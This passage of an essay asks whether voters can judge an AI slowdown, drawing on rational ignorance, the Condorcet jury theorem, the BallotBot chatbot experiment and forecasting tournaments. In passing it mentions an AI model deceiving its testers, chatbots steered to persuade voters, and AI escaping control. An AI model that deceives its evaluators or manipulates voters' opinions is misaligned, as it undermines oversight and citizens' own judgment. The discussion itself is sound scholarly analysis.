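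Somin then considers the obvious remedies. Schooling in the United States has expanded enormously without raising political knowledge much. Special days for public discussion might work for a few subjects, but somebody would have to choose the subjects and speakers, and politicians would try to influence the choice. Moving decisions to small communities would raise p, but not by enough. In a city of 10,000, the odds against deciding a vote are still thousands to one, and at Vermont's town meetings about 20% of registered voters turn up and 7% speak. A community of one or two hundred people could almost avoid rational ignorance, but it would be too small to control most of what affects it.

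Somin's own remedy is to leave more decisions to markets, and to small jurisdictions that people can move out of. A person choosing a car or a town gets what she chooses, so she has a reason to learn about it. This argument works well for cars but hardly applies to technical AI risk, because nobody can buy protection just for herself from an AI system that has escaped control, or move to a county it won't reach. Somin accepts that government may have to provide some goods, such as national defence, however poorly citizens deliberate about them, and protection from dangerous AI looks like one of these.

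His argument also doesn't show that public deliberation about a slowdown is useless. It is strongest against the hope that most citizens will deliberate about most of what government does. During a slowdown, they would need to think hard about one subject, for a limited time, when the stakes may be unusually high. Somin thinks badly informed voters can at least punish obvious disasters such as a lost war, but that would help little if the first obvious AI disaster were irreversible.

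### Do people behave as the rule predicts?

Read strictly, Downs's rule predicts that selfish people learn nothing about politics in order to vote better. Plenty of people know a lot about politics anyway, so they must be learning for some other reason. Somin compares them to sports fans, who memorise statistics without expecting to affect the score. Others feel a duty. In Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013), he argues that a modest sense of civic duty leads to modest effort, which is enough to get people to the polls but not enough for serious study. One can add this to the rule as a term d, for the enjoyment or satisfaction a person gets from learning:

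p × B × Δq + d > c

Adding d lets the rule explain any behaviour, since we can always assume that people study only if they enjoy it. The amended rule can be tested only by checking whether learning responds to p, B or c while d stays the same. A little evidence suggests that it does. People in small communities seem to know more about local politics and participate in it more, as the rule predicts, although they may also care more about neighbours they have met.

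Changes in c are a better test because they have been so large. Over the twentieth century schooling spread and information became far easier to get, yet in 2004 Somin concluded that Americans' political knowledge had risen only very slightly, if at all, since the late 1930s. The rule implies roughly this for selfish voters, whose gain from learning is so small that even a 99% cut in c wouldn't matter. Somin's finding also fits a rival theory, that people are ignorant because they don't realise there is more to know. Incentives alone don't easily explain the fans, who follow politics closely and have plenty of information but still get a lot wrong, as Social Science Space points out. Rational ignorance can't account for their errors, so Bryan Caplan proposed rational irrationality to explain them.

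Downs himself noticed that people pick up a good deal of information in ordinary life without seeking it out. An accountant whose firm starts using AI agents will learn what they can do and where they fail without intending to become a better voter. The surveys suggest that Americans have learned most of what they know about chatbots this way. A slowdown would give them more time to learn like this, but mainly about systems that already exist.

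Small amounts of knowledge that people pick up without effort could matter more than they seem to. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003) models an election in which voters choose how much information to acquire. As the electorate grows, each voter acquires less, as Downs said. But if the first bit of information takes almost no effort to get, the majority is still likely to get the result that serves it, because millions of slightly informed votes add up. *Rational Ignorance and Voting Behavior*, also by Martinelli, models voters who differ in how much effort learning takes them. The share who learn shrinks towards zero, but if learning is almost effortless for some people, a few keep doing it even in a huge electorate, and everyone is better off. In a vote on AI policy, those few might be people who use AI every day, such as software engineers and teachers.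 Both results depend on the uninformed majority not all leaning the same wrong way.

Forcing or paying people to vote doesn't reliably make them study. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, the researchers Meyer and Rentschler conclude that compulsory voting produces more informed voters only if information is easy to get compared with the effort of voting. If it is hard to get, people comply by turning up and guessing. Paying people to learn is a more direct test, and a chatbot experiment in California did this in part.

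### AI assistants as a way to make learning cheaper

An assistant that answers questions in seconds should lower c, and more than a billion people could now ask one about AI policy. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested how much such an assistant helps. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and randomly assigned each to one of three November ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the state's official voter guide. The others got a digital copy of the guide.

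Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions, with the chatbot or guide open, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. On basic questions, whose answers were near the start of the guide, the chatbot made people slightly slower and no more accurate. On questions that required reading further, it raised the share of correct answers from about 76% to 89% and cut the average time from 68 seconds to 61. It also roughly halved the share of wrong answers that people were very sure of, which is encouraging given the Rutgers finding that using AI raises confidence faster than knowledge.

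It is unclear how much of this was learning. About 35% of the messages people sent to BallotBot were quiz questions pasted straight in. Six days later the two groups took a similar quiz without help, and each got about 66% right. People who had gone back to BallotBot during the week scored nine percentage points higher than those who hadn't, but they chose to go back and may have been keener from the start.

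Ash and colleagues also tried to measure c directly, by asking people how much they would want to be paid to answer one more question. The average was about 45 cents for roughly a minute's work, or $26 an hour. At that rate, the fifty hours of study would cost $1,300, not $600. This is probably too high because, as they describe the rules, successful bidders received the amount they had bid, so it made sense to ask for more than their true minimum. The chatbot lowered bids by 6 cents among people who knew little about the measure and by 12 cents among people without a college education, but only if they had seen their quiz scores. It did not lower the average bid across all participants, and the 12-cent figure comes from just 123 people.

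People's behavior without payment fits Downs's theory fairly well. Among those with the guide, 7% clicked through to read about another measure at the end of the survey, and 13% opened the guide again in the following week, although they had a link and an election was less than a month away. The chatbot, BallotBot, raised the first figure to about 12% and had no clear effect on the second. It also got people to spend longer looking into a question of their own, an average of 44 seconds instead of 25.

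BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and today's assistants are far more capable. A better one might cut fifty hours of study to five. That would lower c from $600 to $60, and the altruist would then find it worthwhile to learn about AI policy in almost any election where AI mattered. The selfish voter would still lose about $60 by studying. Quicker answers could help her only if she were already curious, or if the assistant brought the subject up while she was doing something else. A slowdown in training new frontier systems wouldn't take away the assistants people already have.

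All of this assumes that Δq is positive. An assistant could also make it negative, by giving wrong answers or by steering people, and then learning from it would do harm even if it took no time or effort. BallotBot did not detectably change how people voted, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a shift of 20 percentage points in support for two of the measures. There is good evidence that chatbots can change minds. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), cited by Ash and colleagues, people believed a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with an AI that tailored its arguments to them.

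The chatbot in that case was arguing for the truth, but a developer could tell one to argue for something else. BallotBot drew on an official guide that sets out both sides of each measure, and no comparable guide exists for a slowdown. A citizen who asks ChatGPT or Claude whether Congress should halt AI training is using a product of a company that would have to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they favour slowing down in some form, so the bias might not run in the direction she expects. She would already need to know something about the subject to notice it.

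## Checking whether voters' mistakes cancel out

Even if hardly anyone studies AI policy, the electorate could still choose well, as long as badly informed voters make different mistakes that cancel out. Martinelli's millions of slightly informed votes add up to a good decision only if this happens. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of this idea in 1785, and people still argue about whether real voters meet its conditions.

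### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, that p is above one half, and that voters are independent, so that one person's being right makes it no more likely that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be correct the more people vote, and its chance of being correct approaches 100% as the number grows. For an odd number of voters n, the chance is

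P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

If 10,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, about 5,101 of them vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), of 50. A majority needs 5,001 votes, which is two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is instead right 49% of the time, a difference too small to notice in a single voter, the average falls to 4,900 and the majority is right about 2% of the time.

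The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a one-year halt in training would make loss of control less likely, even if nobody knows it yet. But whether the halt's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on values, and it's doubtful that a majority can be correct about those in the same sense.

Independence is harder to defend. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters who have never met can still be wrong for the same reason, because they relied on the same evidence. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters' being right, then n voters are worth roughly

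n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the 10,001 voters are worth about 99, and their majority is right about 58% of the time, not 98%. Adding voters hardly helps, because at this correlation even 150 million of them are worth only 100.

Shared evidence can also mislead voters. Suppose that voters get most of their ideas about AI from the same few sources, which are right 70% of the time. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right when the sources are right, and a 40% chance when the sources are wrong. The average voter is then right 54% of the time. If 10,001 such voters were independent, their majority would be almost certain to be right. But the majority here is right only 70% of the time, because it follows the sources. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a jury theorem that allows for this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy loosely summarizes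 it as saying that a huge group is as good as the facts.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made a similar argument about public opinion. In *The Rational Public* (1992), they studied decades of American polls and found that opinion as a whole was mostly stable and changed for understandable reasons, although individuals often gave ill-informed answers and changed them between surveys. They thought individual errors were largely random and so cancelled out in the average, an effect other writers call the miracle of aggregation.

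Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) states the argument fairly before attacking it. On this argument, people who know nothing about two options should be equally likely to choose either. Imagine a million voters, of whom 990,000 guess and 10,000 know which AI policy is better. The guessers split almost evenly, usually within a thousand votes or so, and the informed 10,000 decide the result. This works only if the guessers do split almost evenly. If 51% of them prefer the worse policy, they give it a lead of 19,800 votes and the informed voters lose. Even 50.6% would be enough to outvote them.

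Caplan thinks voters' errors do tend to go in the same direction, because of rational irrationality. People get comfort or pride from some beliefs, and in politics they can enjoy these beliefs with almost no expected loss to themselves. Someone who votes for a policy that would cost her $10,000 can expect to lose about a sixtieth of a cent from her vote, since it has a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. If she makes a $10,000 mistake when buying a house, she loses all of it, so she takes more care. Caplan means that people relax their standards and stop checking ideas they like, not that they knowingly believe falsehoods. Because many people like the same ideas, they make errors in the same direction.

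Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 randomly chosen Americans the same questions about the economy. The two groups differed clearly on 34 of 37 questions. He argues that the public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too gloomy about the economy. He believes the problem goes beyond economics. In a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, he mentions toxicology and cancer, which are closer to AI risk because they are also technical subjects that frighten people.

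Caplan adjusted for income, ideology and other characteristics to estimate how much economists' beliefs would differ from those of otherwise similar members of the public. He did this because economists might believe what suits them, given their high pay or unusual politics. The method resembles simulated informed opinion, but measures knowledge by a doctorate instead of a high quiz score. Large gaps remained after the adjustment, and income had almost no effect on what people believed about the economy.

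Even after adjusting for self-interest and ideology, Caplan still has to presume that the experts are right. But people who already like markets may be more likely to become economists, and economists who learned from the same textbooks could share the same blind spots. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky explain bad votes differently. They think people vote to express themselves, much as fans cheer for a team, so a person could vote for a tariff without believing anything false about tariffs.

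A survey gap also doesn't show whether people hold on to an error because it comforts them or because they have never heard the argument against it. This matters to the case for giving the public more time, because people who have never heard an argument may change their minds when they do, while the voters Caplan describes have little reason to listen. Caplan concludes that society should rely less on democracy and more on markets, but this remedy suits technical AI risk no better than Somin's similar one.

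### Whether diverse groups correct themselves

In *Democratic Reason* (2009), the political theorist Hélène Landemore is more hopeful. She argues that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and also on their cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how they see a problem, look for solutions and predict results. In her example, the film *Twelve Angry Men*, a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people use a switchblade, and his remark helps to overturn a verdict that nearly all the jurors had supported. Including more people brings in more of these differences, which Landemore thinks gives democracy an advantage over any form of rule by the few.

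For votes and predictions, the benefit of diversity follows from an identity:

(error of the average guess)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose that Chinese AI companies are ten months behind American ones, and three people guess two, eight and fourteen months. Their average guess is eight, so its squared error is 4, while their individual squared errors average 28. The difference of 24 is the variance of their guesses. But a varied group can be badly wrong if its guesses are all on the same side of the truth. Landemore accepts that majority rule amplifies a prejudice that most citizens share. She replies to Caplan that disastrous majority errors require voters to be inaccurate and alike in how they think, and she doubts that this is common in a free society that encourages dissent.

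For discussion, she relies on a result from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. (This is Scott Page, not the Page of *The Rational Public*.) Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example of how it works. A problem has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Three problem solvers, here called Ann, Bob and Cat, can each make only certain improvements. Ann can improve a to b and c to d, Bob only b to c, and Cat only a to b. Ann does best of the three when each works alone, but if she starts from a she gets stuck at b, and so would any number of copies of her. If the three pass the solution around, they always reach d.

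The theorem assumes unlimited copies of each solver. A large random group almost certainly includes Ann, Bob and Cat, while a group of the best performers consists entirely of Anns, so the random group does better. Landemore calls the main conditions reasonable: the problem is hard, everyone is fairly capable, people get stuck in different places, and both the group and the pool it comes from are large enough.

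The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it and trivial once corrected. They left out the condition that no two solutions have the same value. With it, the assumptions already imply that everyone together always finds the best solution and that the best person alone sometimes doesn't. She also thought the theorem was useless for real decisions because it relies on copies, and an employer can't hire fifty copies of the best applicant. When she reran a simulation that Hong and Page had published with the theorem, groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random group, so she attributed their result to randomness.

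*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) summarises the replies. Scott Page showed that the missing condition is easy to supply, and some diverse groups do regularly beat random ones. In Grim and Singer's own replication, nine random agents beat the nine best performers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs, though by only about 2% on average. But they also found that success on one randomly generated problem did not predict success on another, so the best performers were merely lucky. When they made the problems more regular, so that skill carried over between them, groups of experts usually won. Romaniega goes further and argues that, under realistic assumptions, the mathematics favours a form of epistocracy.

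Even defenders of the theorem would have trouble applying it to a vote for or against a halt. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark 2015) shows that no group can satisfy the theorem's assumptions when there are only two options. The theorem requires that every member sometimes fails, which with two options means that every member would stick with the worse one. This contradicts another requirement, that some member can always improve on the worse option. The theorem also assumes that all members value the solutions in the same way, and people arguing about AI plainly don't.

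Few experiments have tested the theorem with people, and their results are mixed. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues found that diversity could beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. Landemore is probably right that people with different backgrounds notice different things, which could be valuable while a legislature is still working out what a slowdown should include. But the theorem adds little support to the claim that a diverse public will then vote for the right slowdown.

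### AI experts and the public

AI experts could serve as the comparison group, as economists did for Caplan. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences.

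| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | About 60% |

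The public was much gloomier than the experts overall, as it was about the economy in 1996. But it was less worried than the experts about truck drivers, and the two groups nearly agreed about regulation, the topic closest to a slowdown. If the public had overestimated every danger, it should have been much keener on regulation than the experts.

This gap doesn't show who is mistaken. Whether an effect counts as "positive" depends partly on what a person values, and 76% of the experts expected to benefit from AI personally, compared with 24% of the public. Pew also didn't make Caplan's adjustments. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, and most of the experts were men. If half of them had been women, the 56% in the table would have been about 50%, which is still far above 17%. Adjusting for income and for optimism about technology might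 close more of the gap. Someone who knows how to build an AI model also isn't necessarily an authority on how it will affect employment.

The questions about jobs are mostly factual, so at least one group must be badly wrong on average, but nobody will know which until AI's effect on jobs is clear. Economists in the 1996 survey also worried less than the public about technology displacing workers, according to the Future of Freedom Foundation's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a review of Caplan's book. Those economists could draw on two centuries of experience with machinery, while AI experts have much less evidence and disagree among themselves.

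Pew's figures are about AI in general. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to technical AI risk. The researchers asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, to rate predictions about the next ten years. The public thought it much more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or that humans would lose control of it. But the experts were a convenience sample, and 62 of the 119 described their own knowledge as basic or merely well-informed. Both groups also answered before the Hugging Face attack, which might have changed some minds in each.

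### Biases that could raise or lower concern

Dread is one reason to suspect that the public overestimates technical AI risk. People tend to fear unfamiliar hazards more than technical assessments suggest they should, and Brauner and colleagues cite research in which the public felt a generalised dread even of cloud computing. Films about murderous robots also give people a vivid picture of AI disaster, while a disaster that engineers prevented is less vivid. Millions of people have seen the same films, so any resulting errors will be correlated.

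Fiction could also lower concern by making a real risk sound like a film plot. Disbelief in rapid change would have the same effect. Across the 71 predictions in the German study, the public thought the changes riskier than the experts did, but less likely to happen within ten years. Someone can find the idea of losing control of AI terrifying and still ignore it because she assumes it is decades away.

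Finding AI useful may also make people less concerned about it. Among the German public, people who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. If some of this correlation comes from people judging a technology safe because they like it, a few more years of using a helpful chatbot could reassure them about technical AI risk without giving them any evidence about it.

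Dread and disbelief bias voters in opposite directions, but nothing makes them equally strong, so one can't assume that they cancel. A slowdown alone wouldn't weaken either. It could help if it gave outside evaluators and journalists time to produce evidence that didn't come from films or company announcements, and if voters then heard about it. Voters' errors would then be less correlated, and in the jury theorem's terms, an electorate equivalent to 100 independent voters might become equivalent to several hundred. The increase would help only if those voters were right more often than not.

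## Asking whether anyone can know what AI policies will do

Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist, doubted that either voters or experts could be right often enough about public policy. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), he argued that the effects of policies are hard to predict because people's behaviour is hard to predict. *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory* (Gunn, 2020) summarises the book chapter by chapter. Friedman uses the word technocracy for any attempt to solve social and economic problems, whether by economists or ordinary voters, because both need to know how big a problem is, what causes it, whether a proposed solution would work and what harm it would do. A bus driver who supports a one-year halt in AI training because he thinks it would prevent a disaster is a "citizen-technocrat" in this sense.

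### Predicting how people will respond

A law works by changing what people do, which depends on how they interpret it. Friedman describes each person's beliefs as a web, built from what that person happens to have read, heard and lived through. These webs differ from person to person, which Friedman calls ideational heterogeneity. People may therefore respond to the same law in different ways, and a lawmaker who imagines what she would do in their place may be wrong about many of them. A statistician can't expect the differences to average out either, because they aren't random.

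The sponsors of a ban on training runs above a certain size may expect companies to stop making their models more capable. But one company might train many models just below the limit, and another might move abroad because it expects stricter laws. A Chinese developer could see a chance to catch up, or could conclude that the Americans had found something frightening. An analyst can list these possibilities, but the effect of the ban depends on how many companies respond in each way, and on responses that nobody has listed.

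Friedman thinks prediction is sometimes possible, because people who went to similar schools and follow the same news share many ideas. He wants social scientists to find out, case by case, how alike the people affected by a policy are. This might be easier for a halt than for a minimum wage, which affects millions of employers and workers. A halt would act directly on a few companies, and some of their leaders publish long essays about what they intend to do. But with so few companies, one eccentric decision could change the result.

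Gunn explains that Friedman doesn't establish how large the errors are and thinks nobody can know in advance whether they will outweigh the good that policies do. The argument is a reason to distrust confident predictions about a slowdown, but without establishing the size of the errors, it doesn't show that all such predictions are worthless.

According to Friedman, most voters don't worry about unintended effects. He uses American surveys and focus groups to argue that people often think the solutions are obvious and that politicians need only good intentions and enough strength to carry them out. Vice President Vance's remark about a Trojan horse also concerned intentions. He may be right that AI companies have selfish reasons for wanting regulation, but that regulation could still reduce the risk, and a law backed by sincere people could increase it.

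### Ignorance that nobody chose

Someone who has never thought about a policy's side effects is radically ignorant of them. Friedman (2017), in *From Political Ignorance to Political Polarization*, credits the term to Sanford Ikeda and contrasts it with rational ignorance. A rationally ignorant citizen knows there is more to learn about AI policy but decides it isn't worth fifty hours, while a radically ignorant one thinks she already knows enough. She might support the ban on large training runs without realising that companies can also improve models through better methods, and so never look up how fast those methods are improving.

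Friedman thinks this describes real voters better than Downs's calculation does. In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he objects that there is no evidence that most voters have considered that their votes may not matter. It would also be odd to stay uninformed because one's vote won't matter and then vote anyway. Somin answers that voting takes less effort than studying, but this explanation still requires voters to have some sense of the odds that a vote will matter.

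Rewarding people for learning should help if they choose to be ignorant, but it may not help if they don't know what they are missing. If the radically ignorant voter were offered $1,000 to become well informed about the ban, she might spend weeks reading about the dangers of large models, because she already knew that topic existed, and still read nothing about better training methods.

In *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, the philosopher Adam Gibbons argues that the two explanations are compatible. A person might hear colleagues discuss a candidate's economic plan and decide not to look into it, while having no idea that some other debate exists. To be rationally ignorant, she only has to prefer doing something else, perhaps because politics makes her anxious, even if she has never worked out the odds of casting a decisive vote. Gibbons also cites psychological research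 suggesting that people respond to incentives without noticing. If so, someone can be ignorant because she has little incentive to learn, without being aware of her ignorance. This last possibility is hard to disprove by asking people what they were thinking, but researchers can still check whether people learn more when the reward rises.

Gibbons expects that many would. People offered a paid quiz learn that there is something to know and what finding it out is worth, so the offer can reach even the radically ignorant. Friedman and a co-author conceded that direct payment was the easiest case for incentives, though they thought it rare. But somebody has to choose the questions, and if the quiz writers have overlooked an important fact, everyone who studies for the quiz will probably overlook it too.

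Gibbons thinks the complexity of the information matters more than whether people's ignorance is rational or radical. He compares predicting a complex society to playing the drums as well as Tomas Haake, a famous metal drummer, which most people couldn't do for any amount of money. If offered a prize, more Americans would probably learn that chatbots guess the next word, but they couldn't learn what a one-year halt would do if nobody knows.

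### Learning more and becoming more certain

Friedman also doubts that the facts people can learn will necessarily improve their judgment. There is always too much to read, so a person needs an interpretation to tell her what matters. Suppose a newcomer to AI first becomes convinced that companies exaggerate their products' power. When she hears that a model deceived its testers, she takes it for marketing and skips the details. Someone who first believed that AI will escape control takes the same test as proof. After a year of reading, both know much more but disagree more than when they began. Friedman calls this the spiral of conviction. He doesn't accuse such people of dishonesty, because with so much to read, it is reasonable to skip what looks implausible. In a passage quoted by Econlib's *ReadWithMe Power Without Knowledge 6 Problems with Epistocracy*, he concludes that "more knowledge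 is not necessarily better than less". He thinks that people who meet several interpretations early on are less likely to get trapped.

This casts doubt on the third step of the public-time argument, in which learning leads to sound views. Friedman cites studies in which well-informed people show more bias in their reasoning than others, and economists who explained away awkward facts about the 2008 financial crisis. But people who had reached the right answer would also be confident and quick to dismiss objections. Telling them apart from people caught in a spiral requires predictions that can be checked against what later happens.

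### How forecasts about AI have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people in 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers so far. The table shows the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

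| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 9% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. But if these four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would occur, and the experts' figures a chance of 1 in 500. Faster progress in general would make all four more likely, so they weren't independent, and it is fairer to count them as one large error than as four. It also wouldn't be safe to assume that AI will always beat the forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023)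 analysed 64 earlier AI questions and found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. But such rules work well for unlikely events and things that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. The experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy further. The gap between the experts and superforecasters and the public counts against the idea that learning mostly makes people dogmatic, although the public may also have put in less effort.

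The institute has since set up a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, and AI has kept surprising them. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI systems to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

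Another survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the best model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, as reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

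Forecasters on the panel did change their minds, which Friedman's spiral would make less likely. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, those who answered twice raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the average rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. These changes were small, and smallest among the public, who probably knew the least about AI.

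The panel's question about mathematics shows that a forecast's outcome can depend on its wording. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that neither counts yet, because the Clay Mathematics Institute has to recognise a solution first, at least two years after publication. The question could therefore still resolve as "no" if recognition comes after the 2030 deadline.

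None of this tests Friedman's main argument directly, because forecasting scores on a mathematics benchmark doesn't require predicting how people will interpret a law and decide how to respond. But the forecasts do show that well-informed people can badly misjudge how fast AI is improving, which matters to anyone designing a slowdown.

Questions about governments and catastrophe are closer to policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey from May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This was a quick and serious intervention, but the question didn't cover it because the models had already been released.

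The same survey asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The eight-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of a slowdown. Progress might be slow because researchers get stuck, which would affect every country, while a halt imposed by one government might not. In the slow scenario, AI is also only a capable assistant to human workers, whereas a slowdown starting now would start from systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Track records don't show whose estimate to trust either, because accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk.

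### What shared ignorance means for a slowdown

If nobody can predict the effects of slowing AI, then probably nobody can predict the effects of carrying on either. Some sceptics about political knowledge conclude from this kind of ignorance that governments should do less. *In Praise of Passivity* (Huemer, 2012) argues that even experts can predict little about what will happen in a society, and that only the simplest and least controversial political claims are reliable. For Congress, passivity would mean leaving AI companies alone. But releasing a new kind of AI system also changes society in ways that depend on how millions of people respond, so for a company passivity would mean not releasing it. Ignorance alone is therefore not enough to settle who should hold back. Friedman's own remedy is to give people more freedom to leave situations that make them unhappy. Like Somin's, it offers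 little protection from an AI system that has escaped control.

Extra time would make some things easier to know than others. Researchers can repeat a test of whether a model deceives people, and Friedman himself trusts agreement among natural scientists more than agreement among social scientists, because people are less predictable than molecules. A similar test of how rival companies and governments would respond to a halt would require slowing something down, so a delay would produce evidence about its own effects that carrying on would not.

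A delay might also postpone other evidence. The median expert on the panel gives a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event does happen by then, there is a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, so a delay of a year or two would probably end before the public had learned much from any such event.

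Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Congress can end a halt, but nobody can recall a model's weights after a company has published them. Suppose a company will release a system unless it learns that the system is dangerous. Let p be the chance that it is dangerous, L the harm it would then do, and D the harm done by waiting a year. If a year of study would catch a dangerous system with probability r, and would never raise a false alarm, waiting is worthwhile when

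r × p × L > D

If p is 1% and the disaster would be 250 times as bad as the delay, r has to be above 40%. If the year teaches the company nothing, r is zero and the delay only does harm. So a halt isn't justified just because it's reversible. Its effects may not be fully reversible either, since a patient might die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find, or a less careful developer might take the lead and keep it. Unintended effects like these count toward D and make it hard to estimate.

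Short trials keep D small. Anthropic's six-week delay could show whether researchers use the time well and whether competitors speed up. It would show less about a year-long national halt, because a company that plans to resume after six weeks has little reason to move abroad. A law that expires after a year would be easier to undo than a permanent one, but companies might stockpile chips and make a sudden jump when they resume. Small trials also can't show whether more capable systems will cause disasters that weaker ones could not.

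Trials would be more informative if people predicted the results first. Before a delay, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could estimate how much ground rivals would gain, how many researchers would leave and whether outside evaluators could confirm that training had stopped. If the panel did no better than a forecast that nothing would change, Friedman's doubts would look stronger. If it did well on several short delays, there would be some reason to listen to its forecasts about a longer one.

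## Comparing public judgment with rule by the knowledgeable

Congress could listen to good forecasters and still make the decision itself. An epistocrat would go further and give knowledgeable people more political power than other citizens. The philosopher Jason Brennan (not Geoffrey Brennan, who compared voters to fans) argues for this in *Against Democracy* (2016). He doesn't want a small group of rulers. In a post for Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), he agrees with Plato that philosopher kings would govern better than voters, but also with Aristotle that no such kings exist.

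### Brennan's argument

Brennan begins with juries. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, describes the five bad ones in the book. One jury ignores the evidence, another relies on wishful thinking or conspiracy theories, and another can't follow the case. A fourth convicts the defendant because of his race, and the last takes a bribe. Hardly anyone thinks a court should imprison a man on such a verdict, even if he happens to be guilty. Together with an earlier article, Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the book gets from juries to epistocracy in roughly six steps:

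1. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people made, or that anyone made incompetently. Brennan calls this the competence principle.
2. The principle applies to elections, because a lot depends on them and the losers have to obey the result.
3. Many electorates are incompetent.
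4. Universal suffrage as it works today is therefore unjust.
5. Limiting power to competent voters may be unjust too, but less so.
6. It would probably also lead to better policies.

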